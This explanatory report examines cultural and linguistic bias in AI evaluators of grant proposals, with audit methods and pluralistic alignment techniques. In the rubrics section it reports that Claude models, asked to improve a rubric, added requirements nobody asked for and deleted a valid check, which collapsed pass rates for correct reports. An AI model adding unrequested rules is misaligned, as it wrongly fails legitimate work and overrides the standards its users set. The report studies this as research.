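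The six models' ratings were closer to the Chinese annotators' than to the Americans', differing by an average of 1.03 and 1.37 points respectively. But the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and the Chinese group usually gave higher ratings on the disputed items. Much of the apparent cultural preference was therefore leniency, although some remained when the team told the models to answer as an American. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of raters separately. B's funder should also check how much of the scale the evaluator uses, since a lenient evaluator will seem to share the standard of any lenient panel.

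Local raters also notice errors that models miss. For *JuICE* (2026), native speakers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 chatbot answers. One story set in Bangladesh put its character in a coffee shop instead of the roadside tea stall a local reader would expect. No LLM judge found more than 48% of the errors these speakers marked. The best judge overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.51 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms. Judges had to locate the exact passage containing each error, which is harder than giving a fair overall score, so the result does not mean that half of their overall scores would be wrong.

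### The same text in another language

Translation offers a cleaner test of invariance, because if two texts say the same thing in different languages, a difference in score can't be due to a difference in quality. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models this way on tasks that together covered 25 languages. They submitted only answers known to be correct, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all. They measured consistency across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the verdicts always match and 0 if they match only as often as they would by chance. The average was about 0.3. Consistency was lower in languages with little training text, and lower for grades from 1 to 5 than for yes-or-no verdicts.

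This low figure exaggerates the problem for some of the judges. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in a reading-comprehension task, so its verdicts in any two languages would match about 95% of the time by chance. They actually matched about 96% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.14. Llama 3.3 had a kappa of 0.07 on the same task but accepted only 79% of the answers, so its verdicts matched in just 69% of comparisons, which is a serious inconsistency. Readers could not tell how different the two models were from the kappas alone.

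The result is also out of date for the best models. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, November 2026) reported a kappa of 0.95 for GPT-6.1 when it checked answers to multiple-choice questions in 23 languages, in a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When GPT-6.1 instead rated the quality of responses in 47 language varieties, which is much closer to a funder's task, its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with human ratings.

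Cheaper models can still be unreliable. The same study tested Jev, which outputs the probability of each verdict and cost between 1/31 and 1/61 as much as GPT-6.1. In languages with little training text, 8.25% of all Jev's verdicts wrongly accepted answers that it had correctly rejected in English, compared with 1.03% for GPT-6.1. The amount of training text did not fully explain the differences between languages, since Jev's verdicts matched its English ones 77.5% of the time in Yoruba but 96.8% in Albanian.

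AI judges can score texts in lower-resource languages too high or too low. A 2024 study of nine languages found that GPT-4 gave inflated scores in lower-resource languages, while other work has found that judges mark such languages down. The effect of translating the instructions also varies by model. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) collected over a million scores from four open models in 27 languages. Translating the instructions into the language of the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Part of Gemma's increase corrected the oddly low scores it had given good texts under the plain English instructions. Still, a funder cannot assume that instructions in its own language will make a judge fairer, or that they will move different models' scores in the same direction.

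A funder that accepts proposals in two languages faces a further problem when a model compares them directly. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models, including GPT-5.1, could choose between a right and a wrong answer. When both answers were in the same language, the models were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was wider in the humanities and social sciences than in mathematics and engineering. In other trials, only one answer was in English. When the question was also in English, most models were more accurate if the English answer was correct, which means they were choosing partly by language. Differences in how predictable each answer was to the model explained some of this preference, but not all.

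A judge that gives consistent verdicts across languages can still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake in every language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) tested replacing a judge's separate verdicts with one vote across the language versions. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point on four of six test sets but fell from 67% to 50% on another.

### Rank reversal and its proposed cure

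A funder that tries to avoid these problems by comparing several evaluators and picking a moderate one may find that the choice doesn't hold across languages. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models score the same software, which AI agents had written for 55 tasks, using judging prompts in eight languages. Seven of the 15 pairs of models changed order depending on the language. GPT-4o's scores averaged 35.6 points out of 100 above GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points below them in Spanish.

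The team proposes a correction that needs no human ratings. It estimates how far each model departs, in each language, from what the model's own average and the language's average would predict, and subtracts the difference. Suppose models X and Y score the same proposals in A's language and in translation:

| | A's language | B's language |
|---|---|---|
| Model X, original | 74 | 58 |
| Model Y, original | 66 | 62 |
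| Model X, corrected | 71 | 61 |
| Model Y, corrected | 69 | 59 |

X averages 66 over both languages. The average in A's language is 70, and the average of all four scores is 65. X's departure in A's language is therefore 74 − 66 − 70 + 65 = 3, and its corrected score there is 71. The same calculation corrects the other three scores. After correction, X scores two points above Y in both languages, so their order no longer reverses.

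On a separate set of human preferences in seven languages, the correction raised the evaluators' agreement with people from 68.7% to 76.6%, so it can do more than make the models agree with one another. But in the table, both models still score the same proposals ten points lower in B's language. The method cannot detect this shift because all the models share it, just as matching by total score cannot reveal a penalty that every criterion shares. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that only an outside anchor, such as human ratings, could correct the shift. The correction can also do harm if a model really is a better judge in one language, by removing that advantage.

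### What happens when institutions move a scorer

There is little public field evidence on what happens when an institution in one country adopts a scorer built in another. The closest cases come from testing companies, which use one scorer in many countries. Zhang, Breyer and Lorenz (2013), in *Investigating the Suitability of Implementing e-rater*, examined whether ETS's essay scorer suited a large English-language testing programme and found a lack of invariance. They thought one possible cause was that test takers resembled one another, perhaps within each country or territory, and warned that the findings might not apply to other test takers. The study shows that even a well-established scorer can lack invariance, but it does not isolate the effect of country.

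Researchers who build language technology often use an LLM judge in a new language without testing it in that language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used LLM judges in new languages. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where a check was needed. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Another translated an English test into Arabic and relied on evidence that the judge worked in English. Eight papers reported no check, including one that used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text.

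Vendors' own reports may not provide the missing evidence. LanguageCert, a language-testing company, published validation evidence for its automated writing scorer that covers stability, consistency and agreement with trained markers. This first phase does not cover effects on subgroups. A staged approach is reasonable, but a buyer in a new country needs evidence about those effects.

### An audit for a buyer in B

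B's funder can't observe true quality, but it can combine several checks that fail in different ways. The sample sizes below are illustrative.

1. Get the details from the vendor. The funder should ask whose documents and ratings the scorer learned from, which languages the vendor tested and what results it has for each group. It should then fix the model version, the prompt and the file format, because results for one set-up may not apply to another. Before seeing any scores, it should write down which results would stop the purchase.

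2. Choose the groups locally. People who know B's applicants should list the differences that might matter, such as caste, region, first language, type of college and the order of the argument. The funder then draws about 200 past proposals that cover these groups, including rejected ones.

3. Collect fresh ratings. At least five local reviewers should rate each proposal, without seeing its author, its institution or the AI score. A second panel from A would show where the two countries' standards differ. The funder should record who the reviewers are and report each panel separately. If B's reviewers barely agree with one another, the funder has no local standard to test against yet.

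4. Test the scorer's stability. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, check first whether a judge measures consistently when the prompt changes, and only then whether it agrees with people. The funder can do the same by scoring each proposal several times under a few equivalent prompts. If the scores vary as much between runs as between proposals, it can stop there.

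5. Compare proposals that B's panel rated equally. Suppose 40 of the 200 use A's house style and the scores vary by 8 points around what the ratings predict. The funder could then estimate the style bonus to within about 2.8 points either way, which is enough to find a bonus of 12 but not one of 2. Ratings are imprecise, so a group with better proposals can seem favoured even by a fair scorer, the same ambiguity that affects the gap in TOEFL scores between European and East Asian writers.

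6. Change the style and keep the content. Local writers could rearrange 50 proposals into the other style, and reviewers would confirm that each pair contains the same claims and evidence. If the changes in score vary by 6 points from pair to pair, the average change is accurate to about 1.7 points. This check needs no measure of true quality, so it is the best evidence of whether the bonus exists. B's reviewers still have to say whether the style deserves one.

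7. Run the scorer beside ordinary review for at least one full call, as la Caixa did in 2022, and let it decide nothing. The funder should compare the final decisions as well as the scores, because staff may defer to the machine or overrule it more often for some groups.

8. Keep checking after launch. Each year, the funder should send a random sample of the proposals that the scorer rejected to full review. In the worked example, about a third of B's rejected proposals would have passed in A's house style, so a sample of 60 should contain about 20 of them. If reviewers found no wrongful rejections among 60, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. The funder should also keep a fixed set of proposals and score it again whenever the vendor changes the model, since a new version may be stricter or more lenient even if the pass mark stays at 70.

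## How applicants adapt to the evaluator

An audit tests a scorer on proposals written by people who knew nothing about the scorer. After one or two calls for proposals, applicants can see which proposals win and change how they write. Coaching schools in mainland China similarly prepared students for the GRE by having them memorise generic passages, and chatbots have made imitation much easier.

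### The feedback loop

This could become a loop in which an evaluator rewards a style, applicants learn it or have AI write in it, later evaluators train on documents that contain more of it, and other styles become rarer. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Evaluators reward a style | Measured in experiments, for confident wording and for AI-written text |
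| Applicants adopt it | Measured for AI use in grant proposals, but not as a response to an AI evaluator |
| Later training data contain more of it | Measured for AI-like text in published grant abstracts; the effect on a later evaluator is inferred |
| Other styles become rarer | Some support from one small experiment and from grant proposals; contrary evidence from published papers |

The loop can run even if nobody retrains the evaluator. Suppose B's funder uses the invented scorer that adds 12 points for A's house style, and always accepts about 37% of proposals. In the first call, 20% of applicants use the style, and they make up 44% of those accepted. If applicants copy the previous winners, 44% of them will use the style in the second call. Scores will then rise, so the funder will have to raise its pass mark to keep accepting about 37%.

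| Call | Applicants using A's style | Quality needed with it | Quality needed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61.5 | 76.5 |
| 2 | 44% | 65.9 | 80.9 |
| 3 | 79% | 71.2 | 86.2 |
| 4 | 97% | 73.1 | 88.1 |

By the fourth call, the style gives hardly any advantage, because nearly all competitors use it too. But an applicant who still opens with the valley now needs a quality of 88 instead of 76.5. Real applicants would probably copy more slowly, which would delay this result but not prevent it.

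Retraining could speed this up. If la Caixa's models removed proposals written in an unusual style more often than others, later training sets would contain fewer examples of that style, because removed proposals never get the peer-review scores used for retraining. This is an inference from how the system works.

### A preference for AI-written text

Applicants who let AI write for them may gain an advantage without studying past winners. In a 2025 experiment, Laurito and colleagues had five language models choose between a person's description and an AI's description of the same product, research paper or film. The models picked GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people picked them 36% of the time.

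*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed these results to see whether each model also favoured its own writing. For products, models chose their own text over the human text 78.8% of the time and other models' text over it 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, which is not statistically significant, although the data cannot rule out an effect of about four points. On this evidence, an applicant would gain from using AI but would not need to know which model the funder uses.

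Results from hiring are less clear. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. Because the comparison is with human writing, much of the advantage might come from using any AI, not just the employer's model. When comparing their own résumés with another model's, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for their own, though DeepSeek-V3 did. Xu and colleagues also suggest that repeated rounds of hiring could entrench winning styles, but they did not simulate applicants changing their behaviour. Simple remedies, such as telling the evaluator to ignore where a résumé came from, reduced the preference for AI over human writing by 17% to 63%.

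If all applicants use AI, which model they use may start to matter. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for the same 500 candidates, then had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, while letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that runs free on a laptop, scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points, but letters by the two small models still scored lowest. In the worst case, where stronger candidates used a disfavoured model and weaker candidates used a favoured one, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their place.

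The study held the candidates' qualifications fixed but did not control for the quality of the letters. Small models may write worse letters, in which case the evaluators judged the letters correctly and erred only in treating them as evidence about the candidates. The effect would be the same for an applicant at B's regional college who cannot pay for a subscription.

### Writing with AI suggestions in India and the United States

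AI help can also change what people write when no evaluator is involved. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025, first released in 2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

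With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American pieces rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a measure with a maximum of 1. To see which group's writing had changed, the team compared each group's AI-assisted writing with the other group's unassisted writing. Indian writing had moved 0.22 standard deviations towards American writing, and American writing had moved 0.12 towards Indian writing. The change went beyond the choice of food or festival. A simple classifier correctly identified the writer's country from the leave emails 82.9% of the time without suggestions, but only 60% of the time with them. Grammar corrections did not explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

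The suggestions saved Indians 35% of their time and Americans 30%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians accepted more suggestions and wrote fewer words per second for each one they accepted. But this measure divides each person's total writing speed, rather than their gain in speed, by the number of suggestions they accepted, so someone who accepts more gets a lower figure even if every suggestion is equally useful. Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), which is better evidence that the suggestions suited them less.

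The experiment was small. Its similarity tests also treat thousands of pairs of essays from a few dozen people as separate observations, so the results are less certain than the reported significance implies. Nobody graded the essays, and people may accept suggestions more freely in a 50-word piece about lunch than in a grant proposal.

### AI use in grant proposals

The best evidence on real proposals comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a Northwestern University study. The researchers obtained about 1,600 confidential proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), including unfunded ones, from two large American universities. They also collected about 131,000 abstracts of funded projects. They used word frequencies to estimate what share of each abstract's sentences AI had modified.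 That share rose sharply from 2023, and abstracts split into two groups, one near zero and one around 10% to 15%.

At NIH, an increase in AI involvement from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. The relationship at NSF was not statistically significant, but the sample was smaller, which would make an effect of the same size harder to detect.

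The team also measured how much each abstract differed from those the same agency had funded the year before. At both agencies, proposals with more AI involvement were less distinctive. Among funded projects, the same increase from low to high involvement was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentiles at NSF and four at NIH. To check whether AI had only made the wording more uniform, the team had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. This barely changed their distinctiveness, so the pattern probably reflects what people proposed to do, not just how they described it.

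Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same investigator, which rules out the explanation that scientists who are always better at winning grants also use more AI. But the scientists chose which proposals to use AI on. A scientist might use a chatbot for a routine project that closely follows earlier work and write up a riskier idea without one. The routine project would then be less distinctive and perhaps easier to fund, even if the chatbot changed neither the idea nor its chances of funding. The study can show that AI use, conventional ideas and funding are correlated at NIH, but researchers would have to assign AI help at random to find out whether AI caused the other two.

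In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian says that both agencies rely on human reviewers, as far as the team knows. These results therefore don't show an AI evaluator rewarding AI text. If AI did help applicants at NIH, it helped them with human reviewers. Still, training a scorer on recent NIH awards will expose it to more AI-like text than training one in 2021 would have.

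### Published papers have not become uniform

AI does not seem to have made writing more uniform at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed all 14,262 CHI papers from 1982 to 2026 and found that vocabulary became more varied. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT, but phrase sharing was back to its usual level by 2026. Words typical of AI, such as "delve", peaked around 2024 and then faded.

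The variety of vocabulary is weaker evidence against a loop than it seems. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, AI suggestions increased the variety of words that Indians used, which made their writing more like the Americans'. The return of shared phrasing to its old level is harder to reconcile with a loop. But Kosch and colleagues studied only accepted papers at one conference. If reviewers had always rejected a style, it would never have appeared in those papers, so studying them could not reveal whether applicants had stopped using it.

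### Does AI help level the field?

Writing help could make evaluation fairer. A scientist who works in a second language spends years learning academic English and may pay an editor for every paper, while a chatbot corrects the grammar in seconds. Wiles and colleagues found in field research that algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and increased hiring. The gain could be larger with an AI evaluator, since Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that models gave plain but correct English about the same overall ratings as native-like English. An applicant might only need to correct the errors, and could still order the argument as is customary locally.

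Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, looked for such a levelling effect in 76,453 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR between 2018 and 2024. Papers with more authors from countries where English is less widely spoken received lower ratings, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it. After ChatGPT appeared, most of these gaps narrowed slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The exception was papers by authors at Chinese institutions, which reviewers no longer rated more harshly than others.

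The exception matters because China is one of the largest sources of ICLR papers and the result is what the levelling argument predicts. But the study did not measure who used ChatGPT, and other things changed in the same years. It also had no independent measure of the papers' clarity, so some of the original gap may reflect real differences in clarity rather than bias.

Interviews with 14 conference participants suggest why the gaps might persist. Several said that as reviewers they used to take grammatical errors as a sign that an author was not a native speaker, and therefore that the science was weaker. As the errors disappeared, they began to read flowery prose and words like "delve" the same way. "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" said one, on realising that she distrusted both. Another participant said that senior colleagues who used to help with writing now left it to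 ChatGPT. Interviews with 14 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but they do show how a reviewer's bias can continue after the errors that first triggered it are gone. In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp argued that offering writing tools as the solution makes authors responsible for a problem that lies with reviewers.

AI writing may also make applications less informative. A study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which Pagan and colleagues cite, found that the most able workers were hired 19% less often once AI could write a good application for anyone. A reviewer who can no longer learn much from the prose may rely more on the university's name, which would hurt the regional college.

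In a system like la Caixa's, where people check what the models flag, AI-like prose might improve an applicant's chances with the models but hurt them with the people.

### Detectors and non-native writers

Some institutions use software to detect AI-written text, which can penalise people who wrote every word themselves. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 test of seven detectors by Liang and colleagues. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of TOEFL essays but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its product treated native and non-native writers significantly differently only in texts shorter than its recommended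 minimum of 300 words.

Those detectors are now out of date. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The share of manuscripts wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0.0% to 100%, depending on the detector. DiVeye wrongly flagged 0.4% and Fast-DetectGPT 25.2%. At those rates, in a call that received 500 human-written proposals, DiVeye would wrongly flag about two applicants and Fast-DetectGPT about 126.

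The study had no native writers for comparison, so it does not show that current detectors are biased against non-native ones. A detector that flags every manuscript is useless regardless of who wrote them. Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a professionally edited version. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's error rate to 31.6% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Paying for an editor could therefore make an applicant more or less likely to be accused of using AI, depending on which detector the funder chose. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

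### When many funders use one evaluator

An applicant who fails with one funder can usually try another. This helps less under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. If every funder in B bought A's scorer, the well proposal would miss the same 12 points everywhere.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied repeated rejection in 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games and compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role. Its models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If ten such decisions were independent, about 0.02% (0.418¹⁰) of people who applied to ten positions would be rejected from all of them, but 4% were. The 0.02% is a rough baseline because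 some positions are stricter than others, but Bommasani and colleagues also found more of these rejections than chance would predict. The result shows that repeated rejection happens in practice, but it doesn't show that writing style causes it, because the games involve no writing.

Using different models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated 20 firms that each interviewed a quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models from different companies choose between pairs of invented applicants. They compared each model with its version before the training that teaches it to follow instructions and match human preferences.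 That training raised the share of applicants rejected by all the models from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the added agreement seems to come from judging skills better, which employers would welcome, but the models also became 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the harm from employers sharing an algorithm is smaller than it appears. If five employers have 50 jobs between them, 50 people get jobs whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing one changes who they are. This is because each employer has to choose from the people the others have not hired.

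Their argument fits grants less well, because one scientist can hold several. Suppose five funders each make ten awards among the same 100 applicants. With one shared ranking, the same ten people could win every award and 90 would get nothing. If the funders chose independently, about 59 would get nothing (100 × 0.9⁵). Limiting each person to one award would leave 50 with nothing in both cases, but the well proposal would still be near the bottom of the shared ranking.

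Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that a shared algorithm loses information. Separate evaluators can correct one another's mistakes, and some will take a chance on an unfamiliar kind of candidate. A single evaluator that combined several algorithms could do as well or better, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is practical. If every funder in B turns down proposals that open with a valley, none of those projects will produce results, and later training data will contain no evidence that the rejections were mistakes.

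## Methods for scoring against more than one standard

To use an AI evaluator without rejecting every proposal that opens with a valley, B's funder needs one that can apply more than one standard. Researchers working on pluralistic alignment try to build models that represent several legitimate standards instead of one average. They designed most of their methods for chatbots or content moderation, so a funder would have to adapt them.

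### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. For the well proposal, an Overton-pluralistic evaluator might report that reviewers who expect the claim first would give it 5 out of 8 and those who expect the context first would give it 7, and explain why.

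Such a report makes the disagreement visible. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that when a model has to give one verdict on an ambiguous standard, it settles a question of values by itself, and the verdict seems to follow from the rubric. But somebody has to decide which verdicts are reasonable. If the funder includes too many, it creates false balance by printing the view of two reviewers in a hundred beside that of the other 98. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Earlier systems produced Overton-style answers by combining several community-specific models, while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to do it.

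A steerable model applies whichever perspective the user names. B's funder could ask for a score by B's standard, and A's funder could use the same model with A's standard. Most institutions want this form, but it can go wrong if the named perspective is too broad. A model told to judge "as a reviewer from B" may apply a stereotype of B.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. In the worked example, 76% of annotators preferred the summary that opened with the claim, so the model would choose it 76% of the time. The developer has to choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues note that this randomness in the model's answers is undesirable where its behaviour needs tight control. Funding decisions probably need that control.

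A funder can't get this distribution just by running a chatbot many times. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with those of real people before and after the training that makes a model follow instructions and match human preferences. For Llama 2 13B, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55 after this training, where 0 means identical distributions. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. The researchers asked several models, and people in five countries, whether someone should follow a local custom or a personal preference. The models could match the majority's choice, but the best correlation with the spread of human answers was only 0.24.

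Even a perfect distribution may be invisible to applicants. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a chatbot can express many views across all its users while each user meets only one. Similarly, an applicant who gets a single rejection cannot tell that a quarter of reviewers would have accepted them.

### Local rubrics in the prompt

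The easiest way to steer an LLM judge is to give it a local rubric, a written scoring guide. A funder, for example, supplies its criteria, a description of each score level and the proposal, and the model returns a score for each criterion. *BenGER* (2026), a test of AI systems on German law, uses a detailed rubric. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the legal problem, a reference solution and the answer to be graded. It scores several parts of the legal reasoning, for a total of up to 100 points. The researchers convert the total to the 0–18 scale of German law examinations, where 4 is a pass, and compare the judge's scores with those of human graders on some of the answers.

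German law has a published doctrine and a state examination, but B's panels may never have written down that they expect the context first. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that AI judges diverged from Arabic-speaking experts on criteria that relied on what native speakers take for granted. It recommends writing that knowledge into the criteria. A criterion such as "Gives suitable local context" would therefore be too vague for B. A better one would say that the proposal should explain who uses the wells, what they have tried and why it failed, and that this explanation may come before the claim.

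The content of a rubric can matter much more than the choice of model. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade reports on security weaknesses in invented computer systems. A report passed only if the judge answered yes to every check. The judges passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports when a researcher had written the checks, but only 2% to 8% when Claude Opus 5.5 had written them. Switching between three Claude models as judge changed the pass rate by only a few percentage points.

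Most of the failures came from checks for something the task didn't require, such as advice on how to fix the problem. Small error rates also compound across checks. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good reports, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good reports (0.95¹⁰) pass all ten.

Asking a model to improve a rubric made the rubric worse. When a model reviewed the researcher's checks for gaps and ambiguities, it added its own requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another rubric, it deleted a check that it had earlier learned from human pass-or-fail labels because it considered the check "vague". If B's funder wrote a careful local rubric and asked a chatbot to tidy it up, the revised rubric could follow A's conventions instead.

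The choice of model may matter more for grants, because the judges in this experiment were all Claude models and the reports had definite right answers. It also mattered more when the team replaced the checks with a general scale from 1 to 5 and required a 5. Haiku then passed 12.5% of correct reports, and Opus passed 79.2%.

Reversing the numbers on a scale can also change the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers in a rubric, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and kept the descriptions the same. When Gemma-4-31B scored summaries twice with the ordinary scale, it gave the same score 97.7% of the time. When it used the reversed scale and its scores were converted back, they matched the originals only 80.8% of the time. For GPT-5.4, agreement fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. This is a practical problem for countries where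 1 is the best mark, as in German schools. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging the results.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) tries to prevent such drift by fixing the interpretation of each criterion in advance, tying scores to passages in the text, and adjusting those scores to the scale human raters use. This brought the models' scores closer to human scores in most of its tests.

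A funder probably can't replace the rubric by just naming the country, because Elle found that this kind of steering had little effect on reward models. Naming a country also assumes that it has one standard, but the participants in Borah's study agreed least when judging situations in their own country.

### Reward models for separate groups

A developer with enough local ratings can train a separate reward model for each group. The developer splits the preference data by annotator group, fine-tunes a copy of a general reward model on each part, and uses the copy that fits the applicant or market. In the worked example, this would be enough to rank B's preferred summary first.

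Real groups share most of their preferences, which makes the distinctive ones hard to learn. Oh and colleagues trained models for seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, on PRISM participants' ratings of chatbot answers. They tested each model on all of its country's preferences, then on only the distinctively local ones, roughly those that contradict the general model. The table gives averages across the seven countries for the smaller of their two base models. Random guessing would score 50%.

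| Training data | All local preferences predicted | Distinctively local ones predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All of the country's ratings | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only ratings that contradict the general model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| The same ratings, with strong contradictions given less weight | 62.7% | 40.6% |

A model trained on all of a country's ratings looked adequate overall but usually got the distinctively local cases wrong. When a model was trained only on the ratings that contradicted the general standard, it learned those cases but lost much of what the country shared with everyone else. A vendor who reports only the overall result could therefore sell the country a "local" model that still mostly follows the general standard.

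The method in the last row multiplies the influence of each rating by

weight = min(exp((r₊ − r₋) / β), 1),

where r₊ and r₋ are the general model's rewards for the text the local person preferred and the text they rejected. The developer chooses β. Suppose the general model is the pooled one from the worked example, which puts the claim-first summary 1.15 ahead. With β at 1, a vote for the context-first summary gets a weight of exp(−1.15) = 0.32. Oh and colleagues reason that a strong contradiction is more likely to be an error or an extreme view. That may often be true, but the rule would also mute B's convention precisely because it differs so clearly from A's.

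Even when a model adapts to individual users, it predicts rare preferences less accurately than common ones. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that on one dataset, ordinary training predicted the choices of people with common preferences 78.8% of the time, but those of people with rare preferences only 31.5% of the time. They trained a model for each group, then trained a single model to reproduce the groups' separate judgments. This raised accuracy for rare preferences to 74.5%, with almost no loss for common ones. A simpler reweighting method reached 72.7%, but lowered accuracy for common preferences by about two points. Zhao and Ni's method also needs a record of each person's earlier choices, which a funder would lack for a new reviewer.

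### Jury learning

A model for all of B would still overrule the one in five of B's annotators who prefer the claim first. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by modelling individual annotators. The method needs a dataset that records who gave each rating and some facts about that person. The system then works in four steps.

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new text, using the text, the groups the annotator belongs to and that person's earlier ratings.
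2. The user fills a jury, usually of 12 seats, by describing who should sit in each. B's funder might give six seats to engineers and six to people who have worked in villages.
3. The software draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. It reports the median of those averages and shows how much the juries differed.

It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict. For instance, an applicant could learn that moving two seats from engineers to village workers would have reversed it.

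Gordon and colleagues tested the system on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. The system's predictions of an individual's rating were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used people's groups but not their individual histories had an error of 0.81 overall, so most of the improvement came from using the individual histories.

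The team also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 moderators whose juries could be analysed gave non-White jurors 2.9 times their share in the original data, and the moderators' juries changed 14% of the outcomes. This shows that the choice of jurors affects the outcomes, but not that the new decisions were better.

For a funder, the main obstacle is a lack of data. The system does not fill a seat if too few annotators fit the description, and even this large dataset had only 54 conservative Hispanic men among the 11,262 annotators used for testing. A funder with 40 reviewers could not train a model like this and might do better to ask the reviewers directly.

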